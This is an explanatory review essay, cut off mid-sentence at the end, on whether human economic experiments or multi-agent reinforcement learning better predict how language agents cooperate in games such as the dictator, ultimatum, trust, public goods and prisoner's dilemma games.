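# Human Economic Experiments or Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Which Better Predicts How Language Agents Cooperate

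## The question, the games, and what people and learning agents do in them

A language agent is a system in which a pretrained language model chooses the actions, such as moves in a game or calls to software tools. When several agents share a budget, a market or a workload, the action that is best for one of them can leave the whole group worse off. Two bodies of research describe how decision-makers behave in that position. Experimental economics studies what people do in controlled games and markets, usually for real money. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error on reward in a shared environment, and its researchers have recorded how those agents end up behaving. The question is which body of research better predicts how language agents cooperate.

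This is a problem of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. A doctor who predicts a patient's recovery from the records of earlier patients has to decide which of them to include, and the prediction depends on that choice. Language agents arguably belong with both human players and reinforcement learning agents, since their models learned from text that people wrote and many were then trained on reward. A forecast may get the level right (how much agents cooperate) but miss the response (how cooperation changes with the incentives) or the course (how it changes over rounds), so neither reference class will necessarily predict all three better than the other.

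### The games and their equilibria

Both literatures centre on the social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (serving themselves at the others' expense) but all do worse if all defect. The usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium depends on what the players want, and the textbook predictions below assume that each player cares only about their own money and expects the same of everyone else.

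In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous second player, who makes no decisions. A dictator who wants only money would keep all of it.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Economists solve the game backwards, starting with the responder. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. The game also has other Nash equilibria. For example, if the responder refuses everything below 40% and the proposer offers exactly 40%, neither gains by changing strategy alone. Economists usually set such equilibria aside because the responder's threat is empty, since refusing a low offer once it arrives costs the responder money.

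In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced, a sender receives some money and chooses how much of it to pass to a receiver. The experimenter multiplies that amount, commonly by three, and the receiver then chooses how much to return. A self-interested receiver returns nothing, so a self-interested sender sends nothing, and both forgo the money that the multiplication would have created.

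The linear public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment e and puts some amount c of it into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by M and divides the result equally among all N players, whether they contributed or not. Each token in the fund therefore pays every player M/N, which economists call the marginal per capita return. With m standing for that return, a player earns:

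e − c + m × (the sum of all contributions)

A player loses 1 − m on each contributed token if m is below 1, but the token makes the group richer if M is above 1. When both conditions hold, each player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed to a shared fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player leaves with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the fund holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player, so the contributors leave with 24 and the free-rider with 44. A player earns 12 tokens more by free-riding than by contributing everything, whether the others all contribute everything (44 against 32) or contribute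 nothing (20 against 8).

The prisoner's dilemma reduces this to two players with two actions. In the version in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the exploited cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays one point more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues define social dilemmas in general using four payoffs: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff of the lone defector and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. This definition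 is a little wider than the one above, because it includes games such as the stag hunt, where a player defects only out of fear that the partner will.

If the game is repeated and the players know which round is the last, defection is the best move in that round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if each round is instead followed by another with a high enough probability δ. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's most recent move. With the payoffs just given, always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Always defecting earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good once δ reaches one third, and alternating between the two actions does no better above that threshold. Two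 players of tit-for-tat can therefore be in equilibrium, but so can two players who always defect, whatever the value of δ. Theory alone doesn't determine which outcome will occur, which is one reason to use a record of past behaviour.

### What people do

Most dictators give something. Engel's 2011 meta-study, the standard survey of the game, found that 64% of dictators gave and that the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. That average includes the dictators who kept everything, so those who gave must have given about 44% on average. Giving also depends on the options available. Some experimenters let dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel reported no statistically significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalyzed his study and found an effect that was both statistically and economically significant. They found the rest of his results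 robust. Their reanalysis appears in FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points and a range from 26% to 58%. Responders rejected 16.2% of offers, and that rate varied much more, from zero to 40%. These spreads are between the averages of whole experiments. The spread between individuals within an experiment remains unknown because the underlying papers seldom reported it.

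The size of the stake affected offers less than one might expect. The share that proposers offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest stake in the data and the largest, which was 17.6% of annual income per head. Rejections became rarer as stakes rose. They also became rarer as offers improved, by about half a percentage point for each extra point offered. Rejection rates were more than 12 percentage points higher in experiments that asked responders to name in advance the lowest offer they would accept, instead of showing them an actual offer, even though the payoffs are the same. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical money, which limits how directly these averages can be compared with the answers of an unpaid language model.

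The trust game is the most widely studied of these games. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) compiles 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders typically send around half of their endowment and receivers return somewhat more than a third of what they receive, so the average sender roughly breaks even when the amount sent is tripled. According to the paper's highlights, people send less when the experimenter pays only a random selection of them, and less when the counterpart is simulated. Receivers return less when they are students, when they play both roles, and when the multiplier is lower. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis by Johnson and Mislin with 84 experiments, attributed about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness to changes in experimental protocol. A forecaster who uses the human average without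 matching the protocol therefore ignores much of what these experiments have shown.

In public goods games, people's contributions start well above the equilibrium and drift toward it. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, gathered 237 games with 17,940 participants. The average contribution began at 49% of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. At those rates, each of the four players in the worked example would contribute about 10 tokens in the first round and about 5.5 in the tenth. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups of participants. A higher return per token, communication among the players, keeping the same group together, and a positive description of the task all raised contributions. Unequal endowments, experienced players, and asking people beforehand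 what they expected the others to do lowered them.

Researchers disagree about why contributions fall, and the answer bears directly on the choice between the two reference classes. One explanation is conditional cooperation, meaning that people cooperate when others do or when they expect others to. In the version that *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes and then argues against, cooperative players start out expecting too much of others, find that others contribute less, and cut back in disappointment. The competing explanation is that many players do not understand the game at first. They contribute a middling amount because they are unsure, then gradually learn from their earnings that contributing costs them money.

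Burton-Chellew and West found a way to set the two against each other. A player can learn from payoffs only if their own choices visibly affect those payoffs, and in a large group the contributions of others swamp the effect. So they calculated the share of a player's possible payoff range that the player controls:

influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)]

The numerator is the most that a player can lose by contributing, per unit of endowment, and m(N − 1) is the most that the player can gain from the others' contributions. In the worked example, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. If people learn from payoffs, contributions should fall faster where influence is high. If they are disappointed altruists, the speed of the fall should depend on who is in the group, not on the group's size or the return.

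To isolate payoff learning, the two researchers had participants put virtual money into a "black box" and see what came back, without knowing that other players existed. With influence at 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. With influence at 11% or 12%, they finished at just over half, which suggests that on average the players had learned nothing. The 237 ordinary games showed the same relationship, with contributions falling faster in smaller groups and at lower returns. A further check used ten games in which m was above 1, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. People still started at only about 66%, which fits confusion much better than altruism.

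Burton-Chellew and West conclude that humans in general are not altruistically motivated to help others in these games, which goes further than the evidence. Their data show that learning from payoffs contributes quite strongly to the decline, but there is little to be confused about in the dictator game, where players who hand over money can see exactly what it costs them. Other researchers, who ask people how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by the rest of the group, estimate that only 4 to 10% of players are confused, compared with roughly 50% in earlier estimates. *The stability of conditional cooperation* also lists as a settled fact that cooperation "rarely disappears altogether" when anonymous players repeat a dilemma. It would disappear if players learned only from payoffs and had fully worked them out.

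But if payoff learning drives even half of the decline, people behave somewhat like reinforcement learners over repeated rounds, and the two reference classes overlap in how play changes. Some modellers take this for granted. *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* (Tamura and Morita, 2024) uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to model human decision-makers who lack the rationality that game theory assumes.

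Punishment can stop contributions from declining. Fehr and Gächter added a stage to the public goods game in which players see one another's contributions and can pay to reduce someone else's earnings. The equilibrium prediction is still that nobody contributes, because punishing costs money and a self-interested player has no reason to do it in the last round, which the other players know. People punish free-riders anyway, and contributions hold up or rise. Expressing disapproval without reducing earnings apparently works less well over the long term, according to *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*.

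These averages come from particular groups of people. Of the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, 28 came from the United States, and in 64% most players were students of economics or business. Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game, and in some places the dictator and public goods games, to 15 small-scale societies and found far more variation than researchers had expected from university samples. Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon offered an average of 26% of a 160-dollar sum. Offers were higher in societies where people relied more on market exchange in daily life. No society matched the prediction that self-interested players would offer almost nothing and accept any offer.

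The evidence on culture is also mixed. One comparison found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. Oosterbeek and colleagues found significant regional differences in what responders reject but not in what proposers offer. Roth and colleagues, who ran experiments in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo, found substantial differences in ultimatum bargaining but none in a market game. The distribution of human behaviour shifts with the game, the protocol and the population, so anyone forecasting from experimental economics has to specify which distribution they are using.

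### What learning agents do

A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of the game. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After every step it moves that estimate a little toward what it has just experienced:

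Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In deep Q-learning, a neural network supplies the estimates. Most of the classic experiments on social dilemmas use independent learners, which are reinforcement learners that each maximise their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Their rewards don't include anyone else's payoff, so any cooperation has to come from the environment and the learning process.

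Sandholm and Crites (1996) ran an early test in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, rewarding each Q-learner with its own payoffs from the game. Against a fixed opponent that played tit-for-tat, the learners found that cooperating was the optimal reply. They had much more trouble against another Q-learner, because each was adapting to a partner that was also changing. Learners with a longer memory of past moves and a longer period of exploration did best. A reward maximiser can therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates, but two that both start from scratch may not learn to cooperate with each other.

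In matrix games, a player cooperates by choosing a single action. Leibo and colleagues wanted situations in which cooperating or defecting takes a long sequence of moves that an agent has to learn, so they trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners in two small gridworlds. In Gathering, a player earns 1 for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Neither player gets any reward or penalty for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million training steps, agents that had trained where apples were scarce, or where hits removed the rival for longer, fired often, while agents that had trained where apples were plentiful fired much less.

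In Wolfpack, by contrast, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both are close by. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint capture was larger. Some cooperative pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

To check that these were dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive and peaceful policies against each other and measured the average payoffs. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, and the same structure appeared in Wolfpack. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. The researchers suggest that larger networks help agents learn whichever behaviour is more complicated. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder to learn than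 hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

A learner in Gathering is rewarded only for its own gains, yet its behaviour ranges from peaceful to aggressive depending on how quickly apples grow. The common shorthand that people are nice and reinforcement learners are selfish is therefore too crude.

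Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, placed independent deep Q-learners in a shared orchard and rewarded each for the apples it collected. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the next episode. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases during training.

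For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and collected the apples they came across. The orchard stayed healthy, and the agents learned not to use their time-out beam, since it brought them no benefit. As they got better at harvesting, each took apples as fast as it could, and the stock ran out about halfway through an episode. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. Yields recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents discovered that hitting a rival with the beam, which removed it for 25 steps, left more apples for themselves, not because they had learned restraint. As they fired more, fewer agents harvested at any one moment, and the orchard survived. In runs without the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable.

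Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a territory, drove the others out and collected more than they did, from a smaller area. Inequality rose on maps that made such exclusion easy. Perolat and colleagues point out that people in comparable video-game experiments also often preserved the resource by dividing it into territories. A count of the apples left would not distinguish the two outcomes, but the people reached what the researchers call cooperative solutions, while the agents reached theirs by shooting.

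Independent learners do badly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma partly because each ignores the fact that the other is learning. Foerster and colleagues, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), removed that blind spot with a method known as LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters, θ₁, to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and takes the opponent's parameters θ₂ as given. A LOLA learner instead raises

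V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The term Δθ₂ is the step the opponent is about to take to improve its own return V₂. The gradient ∇ is with respect to θ₂, and η is the opponent's learning rate. The step depends on θ₁ because what the opponent learns depends on how the learner acts. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, LOLA differentiates through this dependence, so the learner accounts for how changing its own policy will alter what the opponent learns next.

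In the prisoner's dilemma this favours reciprocity. If I meet defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, your next learning step moves you toward cooperating, which benefits me. Foerster and colleagues trained two such agents, each rewarded only with its own payoff, and the pair learned something close to tit-for-tat. With high probability, each cooperated when the other had cooperated and defected when the other had defected. Independent learners in the same game did not learn this strategy. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat.

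LOLA needs the opponent's parameters or a working model of them. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for being shaped in return. *LOQA* (2024) reviews later methods that try to fix such defects. LOLA's result still matters here because it shows that the outcome of a repeated dilemma between selfish agents depends on their learning rule as well as their rewards.

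### Where the two records give different forecasts

Go back to the four players with 20 tokens each. The human record forecasts an opening contribution of around 10 tokens and a slow decline. Independent learners that had mastered the game would contribute close to nothing from the first round, since every token costs its owner 0.6. That looks like a clean test, but there is a catch. A learner at the very start of training picks its actions at random, and random contributions also average 10 tokens. A language agent that puts in half its endowment may therefore resemble a person, or it may simply have failed to grasp the rules. (Burton-Chellew and West would add that the same goes for the person.)

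The dictator and ultimatum games leave less room for this. A dictator that has learned from its own reward loses something with every unit it gives away, and a responder that has learned the same way does better to accept a small offer than to get nothing. But refusing a tiny offer loses the responder only a tiny reward, which is a weak signal to learn from, and Roth and Erev argued in 1995 that simple reinforcement learners can therefore stay far from the equilibrium for a long time. This makes giving in the dictator game a better way to tell humanlike behavior from that of learning agents.

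Changes in incentives often don't show whether human experiments or multi-agent reinforcement learning better predicts a language agent's behavior. People contribute more when the return per token is higher, and learners in Gathering fight less when apples are plentiful, so a language agent that cooperates more when it gives up less by doing so fits both. Changes that leave payoffs the same are more informative, because people respond to them, while an agent that has learned only from payoffs in a gridworld has no description to read. A friendlier description of a public goods game raises human contributions, and a change in how human responders state their decision makes them reject more often.

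Reciprocity in repeated play is probably the least useful evidence, although it is the most striking to watch. Conditional cooperators match what others do because, on the usual account, they care about fairness, while LOLA agents do so because influencing what the other player learns increases their own reward. Their moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can look the same. They would have reason to act differently only in a round that both players know is the last, when reciprocating no longer earns anything.

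## Arguments from how language agents are made

How a system was built is some guide to how it will behave in a game it hasn't been tested on. Language agents might behave like people because their models learn from human text, or like reinforcement learners because developers then change the models in post-training, using human feedback, written examples or reward.

### The case for human data

During pretraining, a model learns to predict how existing text continues. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) argues that this training, together with later training to respond as a person would, makes language models "implicit computational models of humans". The paper describes two kinds of text from which models learn about human behaviour. News articles, reviews and forum posts show people bargaining, choosing and explaining their choices.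 Published social science, most of which is probably in the training data, describes people's behaviour directly. Training rewards a model for assigning the right probability to each continuation, not for giving an average answer. If 64% of people give something in the dictator game, a faithful model should give in about 64% of runs, rather than hand over the average of 28% every time.

Economists distrust this kind of evidence because text records what people say rather than what they do. Horton and colleagues reply that the internet also contains purchase records, ratings and candid accounts of how people planned to negotiate. Such data probably help more with prices, since transactions are often recorded, than with anonymous giving, which leaves almost no record.

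A bigger problem is that being able to imitate people doesn't mean acting like them by default. Horton and colleagues, who want to use models to learn about humans, note that the match to human responses depends on the prompt, which a researcher can rewrite until the match improves. This helps them simulate people but makes it harder to forecast how deployed agents will behave. A model that can play an altruist or a profit-maximiser on request may have no single human disposition for the experiments to reveal, and a company that deploys it will write the prompt to get work done rather than to match human responses.

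The published social science also includes game theory. Horton and colleagues compare a student who has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma with a better student who has learned what a Nash equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game. Both would answer "defect" in an exam on the prisoner's dilemma. So a language agent that had learned only from human text could still play the equilibrium, because that text describes it.

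Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, go further and describe people as if they worked like language models. This is striking because Leibo also led the Gathering and Wolfpack experiments, in which reward explained everything the agents did. In the new theory, people decide as if by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? A prediction network, p, supplies the answers by completing patterns. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. Her action is a sample from

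p(action | memories, what she sees, "what does Alice do next?")

The model contains no number for how much Alice values either fruit. Goals such as making money are just more words in the context, and they usually follow from the role a person takes on. Applied to a public goods game, the theory suggests that contributions depend heavily on whether a player sees the game as a charity appeal or a business deal.

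Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, and they think that reward theories and their own theory are both general enough to account for all the facts. They prefer their own because it is simpler, as the modeller doesn't have to specify a reward function. It also explains where tastes come from, such as a liking for the music one grew up with, while reward theories usually assume them. To show that their theory is no less powerful, they express a reward problem in words. If the context contains the goal of a game, which is to maximise r, a description of the current state and the question of what the player does next, a strong enough network will output the move that maximises r.

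This argument makes the theory better at explaining how agents play but worse at predicting it. If pattern completion can produce both fair and ruthless play depending on the words in the context, we can't predict how much an agent will contribute just from knowing that it works this way. The claim that the theory is simple is also debatable, since it replaces a reward function with a network trained on an enormous amount of text. The theory does support the narrower expectation that rewording a game will change how agents play it, even if the payoffs stay the same.

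### The case for reinforcement learning

Leibo and colleagues also wrote that the most powerful AI systems did not emerge from reinforcement learning. This fairly described where models got most of their knowledge, but it fits current practice less well. Developers use reinforcement learning to make answers score well with human raters, or with a model of those raters. They also use it to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering and are rewarded for correct results in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The argument for MARL is that systems optimised for reward should come to behave alike, and in a one-shot dilemma optimisation favours defection.

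However, the reward that trained the model is usually not the payoff in the game. A learner in Gathering gets its reward from apples. A language agent is told that it will earn 44 tokens, but its weights stay the same whether it earns them or not. The rewards that changed its weights came from raters and correct answers. If the raters preferred considerate answers, reinforcement learning may have made the model more generous than the text it started from. Reward for correct mathematics may help it work out that free-riding earns 12 tokens more, but that skill doesn't give it a motive to free-ride. Still, a model trained to find right answers might treat every game as a problem with a right answer, and the textbook answer is to defect. Researchers can remove the mismatch between reward and payoff by training a model on the game's payoffs.

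The agents in classic MARL experiments are small or medium-sized networks that learn mainly from reward. They use little human data, and a researcher specifies their objective. Language models are very large, learn mainly by predicting human text, and have no explicit objective. MARL methods also need a great deal of experience and require much more compute with networks that large. Size matters to someone applying these methods, but the missing objective matters more to a forecaster, because MARL's predictions start from an objective. It remains unclear how far MARL's remedies for social dilemmas, such as contracts and reputation, carry over to language agents, although some early trials were encouraging.

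Selection may favour defection whatever the agents' objectives are. Suppose users keep the agents that earn more and replace the rest with copies of them. This is a form of payoff-biased imitation, a population process in which agents copy the strategies that earned others more. The usual model is the replicator equation, in which the share x of a strategy changes at the rate x(π − π̄), where π is the strategy's average payoff and π̄ is the average across the population. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. If a share x of the population cooperates and partners meet at random, cooperators earn 3x on average and defectors earn 1 + 3x, which gives

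dx/dt = −x(1 − x)

Cooperation therefore declines from any starting point below 100%. A population that starts with 99% cooperators falls to 50% after about 4.6 units of time, so a humanlike disposition at the start only delays the loss of cooperation.

But this calculation assumes that users select on each agent's own earnings. A company that runs a whole team of agents would care about the team's total, which is 6 for two cooperators and 2 for two defectors. Developers also select on user approval and test scores, so the argument depends on who is choosing and what they measure. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) treats the effect of selection as an open empirical question. It examines which tendencies spread when higher-earning language agents survive or multiply in a collective-risk dilemma, where members of a group must make individual sacrifices to avoid a shared loss.

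### Where the two overlap

Economists used reinforcement learning to describe people long before language agents existed. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) uses data from three games that people played ten times, with a new opponent or group each time. In all three, one player gets nearly everything at the subgame-perfect equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium without empty threats).

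People approached that equilibrium in two of the games. In a market game, typically with nine buyers bidding for one seller's item, the share of tenth-round bids at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40% to over 70% across countries. In the "best shot" game, where only the larger of two contributions to a public good counts, the equilibrium was the most common outcome by the tenth round. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, proposers in all four countries most often began by demanding half. In the tenth round, the most common demand was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but it was 60% in Israel, and demands in Japan clustered at 55% and 60%.

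Roth and Erev modelled all this with a very simple learner. Each player has a propensity q for each strategy k and plays it with probability

p(k) = q(k) / (the sum of all the player's propensities)

A player who earns x from strategy k adds x to q(k), the propensity to play k, and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its propensity. In a simplified ultimatum game, two players divide 10 units, and each has nine strategies with propensities that initially sum to 10. If the nine start out equal, each has a probability of about 11%. A proposer who demands 5 and gets it will demand 5 again with a probability of 41%. A responder who accepts an offer of 1 will use the same strategy again with a probability of only 19%. Refused demands add nothing to the proposer's propensities, so proposers tend to abandon extreme demands before responders learn to accept them.

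The simulations reached the equilibrium quickly in the market game, moved toward it in the best shot game, and stayed far from it for a very long time in the ultimatum game. When Roth and Erev started the learners with the behaviour seen in each country's opening rounds, the simulated ultimatum games diverged between countries much as the real ones had.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, got a similar result from the replicator equation. With 40 units to divide and every strategy equally common at the start, proposers settled on offering 9, or a little over 20%. Once few proposers make low offers, responders who would refuse them lose almost nothing, so they survive and make low offers unprofitable. The result also depends on who makes more mistakes. If responders err ten times as often as proposers, the offer stays at 9, but if proposers err ten times as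 often as responders, it falls to 2 or 3.

An offer well above zero is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a human sense of fairness. But people offer about 40% on average, nearly twice the offer in this model, so an agent that offers 40% or more still looks more like a person.

Roth and Erev's simulations suggest how the two reference classes might fit together. They took initial behaviour from human data and used reinforcement learning to model how it changed. Pretraining might likewise give a language agent its initial tendencies, which reward then shifts. In games like the market game, where the starting point hardly matters, the two reference classes would soon give similar predictions. In games like the ultimatum game, where it matters more, human data might remain useful even after a lot of training on reward. The analogy is imperfect because a reward in one game can change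 a language model's behaviour in many others, while each propensity in Roth and Erev's model belongs to a single strategy in a single game.

Reinforcement learning also describes people imperfectly. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* tests a broader model, in which players also learn from what their other strategies would have earned. The estimates generally reject pure reinforcement, and they suggest that players give these forgone payoffs about half the weight of the payoffs they receive. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares simple models in a public goods game. A model of conditional cooperation reproduced the human decline, with contributions falling from 48% of its endowment to 7%, but the contributions of a Roth–Erev reinforcement learner fell by only three percentage points. In a repeated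 prisoner's dilemma, the same learner cooperated in 42% of rounds, which is within the human range.

MARL has borrowed from economics in turn. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave reinforcement learners a dislike of unequal outcomes, using a formula that economists had developed to explain human play. With N players earning r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

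Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other players. The parameter α measures dislike of being behind, roughly envy, and β measures dislike of being ahead, roughly guilt. Consider again the free-rider who earns 44 tokens while three contributors earn 24 each. Being 20 tokens ahead of everyone reduces the free-rider's utility to 44 − 20β, whereas contributing would give everyone 32. If β is above 0.6, the player prefers to contribute.

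Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five learners in two gridworlds. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to find good outcomes for the group in either. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and guilt made agents clean more. In Harvest, an orchard like the one in the experiments by Perolat and colleagues, envy worked better. Agents could fine one another, and a single envious agent was enough to improve the outcome by punishing overharvesting.

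Researchers can give MARL agents any reward function, so MARL can predict cooperation as easily as defection. If the agents cooperate because researchers gave them a preference copied from human experiments, the result can hardly count as a success for MARL over human data. A fair comparison therefore needs independent learners, whose rewards include only their own payoffs.

### Level, response and course

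In a public goods game, let C(m, t) be the average share of the endowment that agents contribute in round t when each contributed token pays m to every player. The level is the value of C in a particular game and round, the response is how C changes with m or another incentive, and the course is how C changes with t. A forecast of 50% in every round would match people's level in the first round but get their course wrong.

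Measuring how much a group of identical agents cooperates reveals little about how those agents respond to changed conditions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* points out that when copies of one model make up the whole group, an agent that adjusts to the stakes may produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule. An experimenter has to change the stakes or the partners to tell them apart.

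Changes in cooperation over repeated rounds are harder to compare because the two kinds of agent learn differently. An independent learner changes its weights over thousands of episodes, while a language agent playing ten rounds usually keeps the same weights and adapts only because its prompt contains the record of earlier rounds. A researcher could compare those ten rounds with the fixed policy of a learner that has finished training or with the learning curve of one still in training, and the two comparisons can give opposite forecasts.

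### What each candidate predicts

Equilibrium theory is a third candidate. It predicts that agents will work out the game and play a best reply, whether they learned to do so from reward or from a textbook. In the table's columns for learners and equilibrium, players are assumed to care only about their own payoffs. For people in the prisoner's dilemma, the table gives the range that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* uses.

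| Situation | People | Independent learners | Nash equilibrium | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% cooperate | Defect once trained | Defect | Learners and equilibrium |
| Low ultimatum offer | Responders often refuse | Accept in the end, but may refuse for a long time | Accept if the equilibrium excludes empty threats; otherwise either | Refusal: people and learners in training. Acceptance: trained learners and equilibrium |
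| Public goods contributions over rounds | Start near half and decline | Start near half if choices are random, then decline at a speed that depends on the learning rule | Zero throughout | People and learners in training; trained learners and equilibrium |
| Restart after the last round | Contributions jump back up | Continue from where they stopped | Zero before and after | Trained learners and equilibrium |
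| New wording, same payoffs | Contributions change | No change | No change | Learners and equilibrium |

Fully trained learners and equilibrium theory give the same prediction in every row, at least if the equilibrium excludes empty threats. A language agent that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is therefore evidence against the human forecast, but not a reason to prefer MARL to equilibrium theory. These simple games can favour MARL over equilibrium theory only when they show learning in progress, such as refusals that gradually become rarer. MARL is more useful in settings like Gathering, where the equilibrium is hard to work out by hand.

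The jump in contributions after a restart is a better test of the human forecast than the earlier decline. A player who had only learned from payoffs that contributing loses money would have no reason to start contributing again, so the jump suggests that payoff learning doesn't fully explain people's behaviour. For a language agent, the test is informative only if the earlier rounds stay in the prompt, because an agent whose prompt has been cleared is playing a new game.

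The effects of rewording a prompt need careful interpretation, because a language model may change its answer over an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the options. A shift in the model's answers supports predictions from human experiments only if people's answers shift in the same direction.

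## One-shot games in which language models resembled people

Researchers have had language models play the classic one-shot games since 2022, and the models' choices have often resembled people's. In the trust game, for example, models usually sent about half their money, as people do. Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and some later ones defect far more often, so the results may not hold for current language agents.

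Some researchers ask a model what a named participant decided, which tests whether it can predict people. Others put the model itself in the player's position, which is closer to what a language agent does when deployed. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other.

### Dividing money

Horton and colleagues used six dictator games from a 2002 experiment by Charness and Rabin, in which the dictator chooses between two fixed divisions, "Left" and "Right". In one game, Left gives each player 400 and Right has the larger total. Among human players, 52% chose Left. Horton's team had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model play each game 100 times, at a setting that allows some randomness in the answers.

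When the prompt didn't tell the models what to value, they chose quite differently from people. Llama tended to favor its own payoff, and the other three tended to favor the larger total payoff. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most capable GPT-3 model in an earlier version of the experiment also favored efficiency, always choosing the division with the larger total. The models did not reproduce Charness and Rabin's results, even though those results were almost certainly in their training data.

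A single fixed preference can't reproduce a divided population. When Horton and colleagues told GPT-4o to care only about the total, it always chose Left in one game and never in the other five. People chose Left between 27% and 78% of the time in those five. The researchers therefore mixed three types of agent, with instructions to care only about the total payoff (E), only about fairness (I), or only about their own payoff (S). They chose the shares w that minimised

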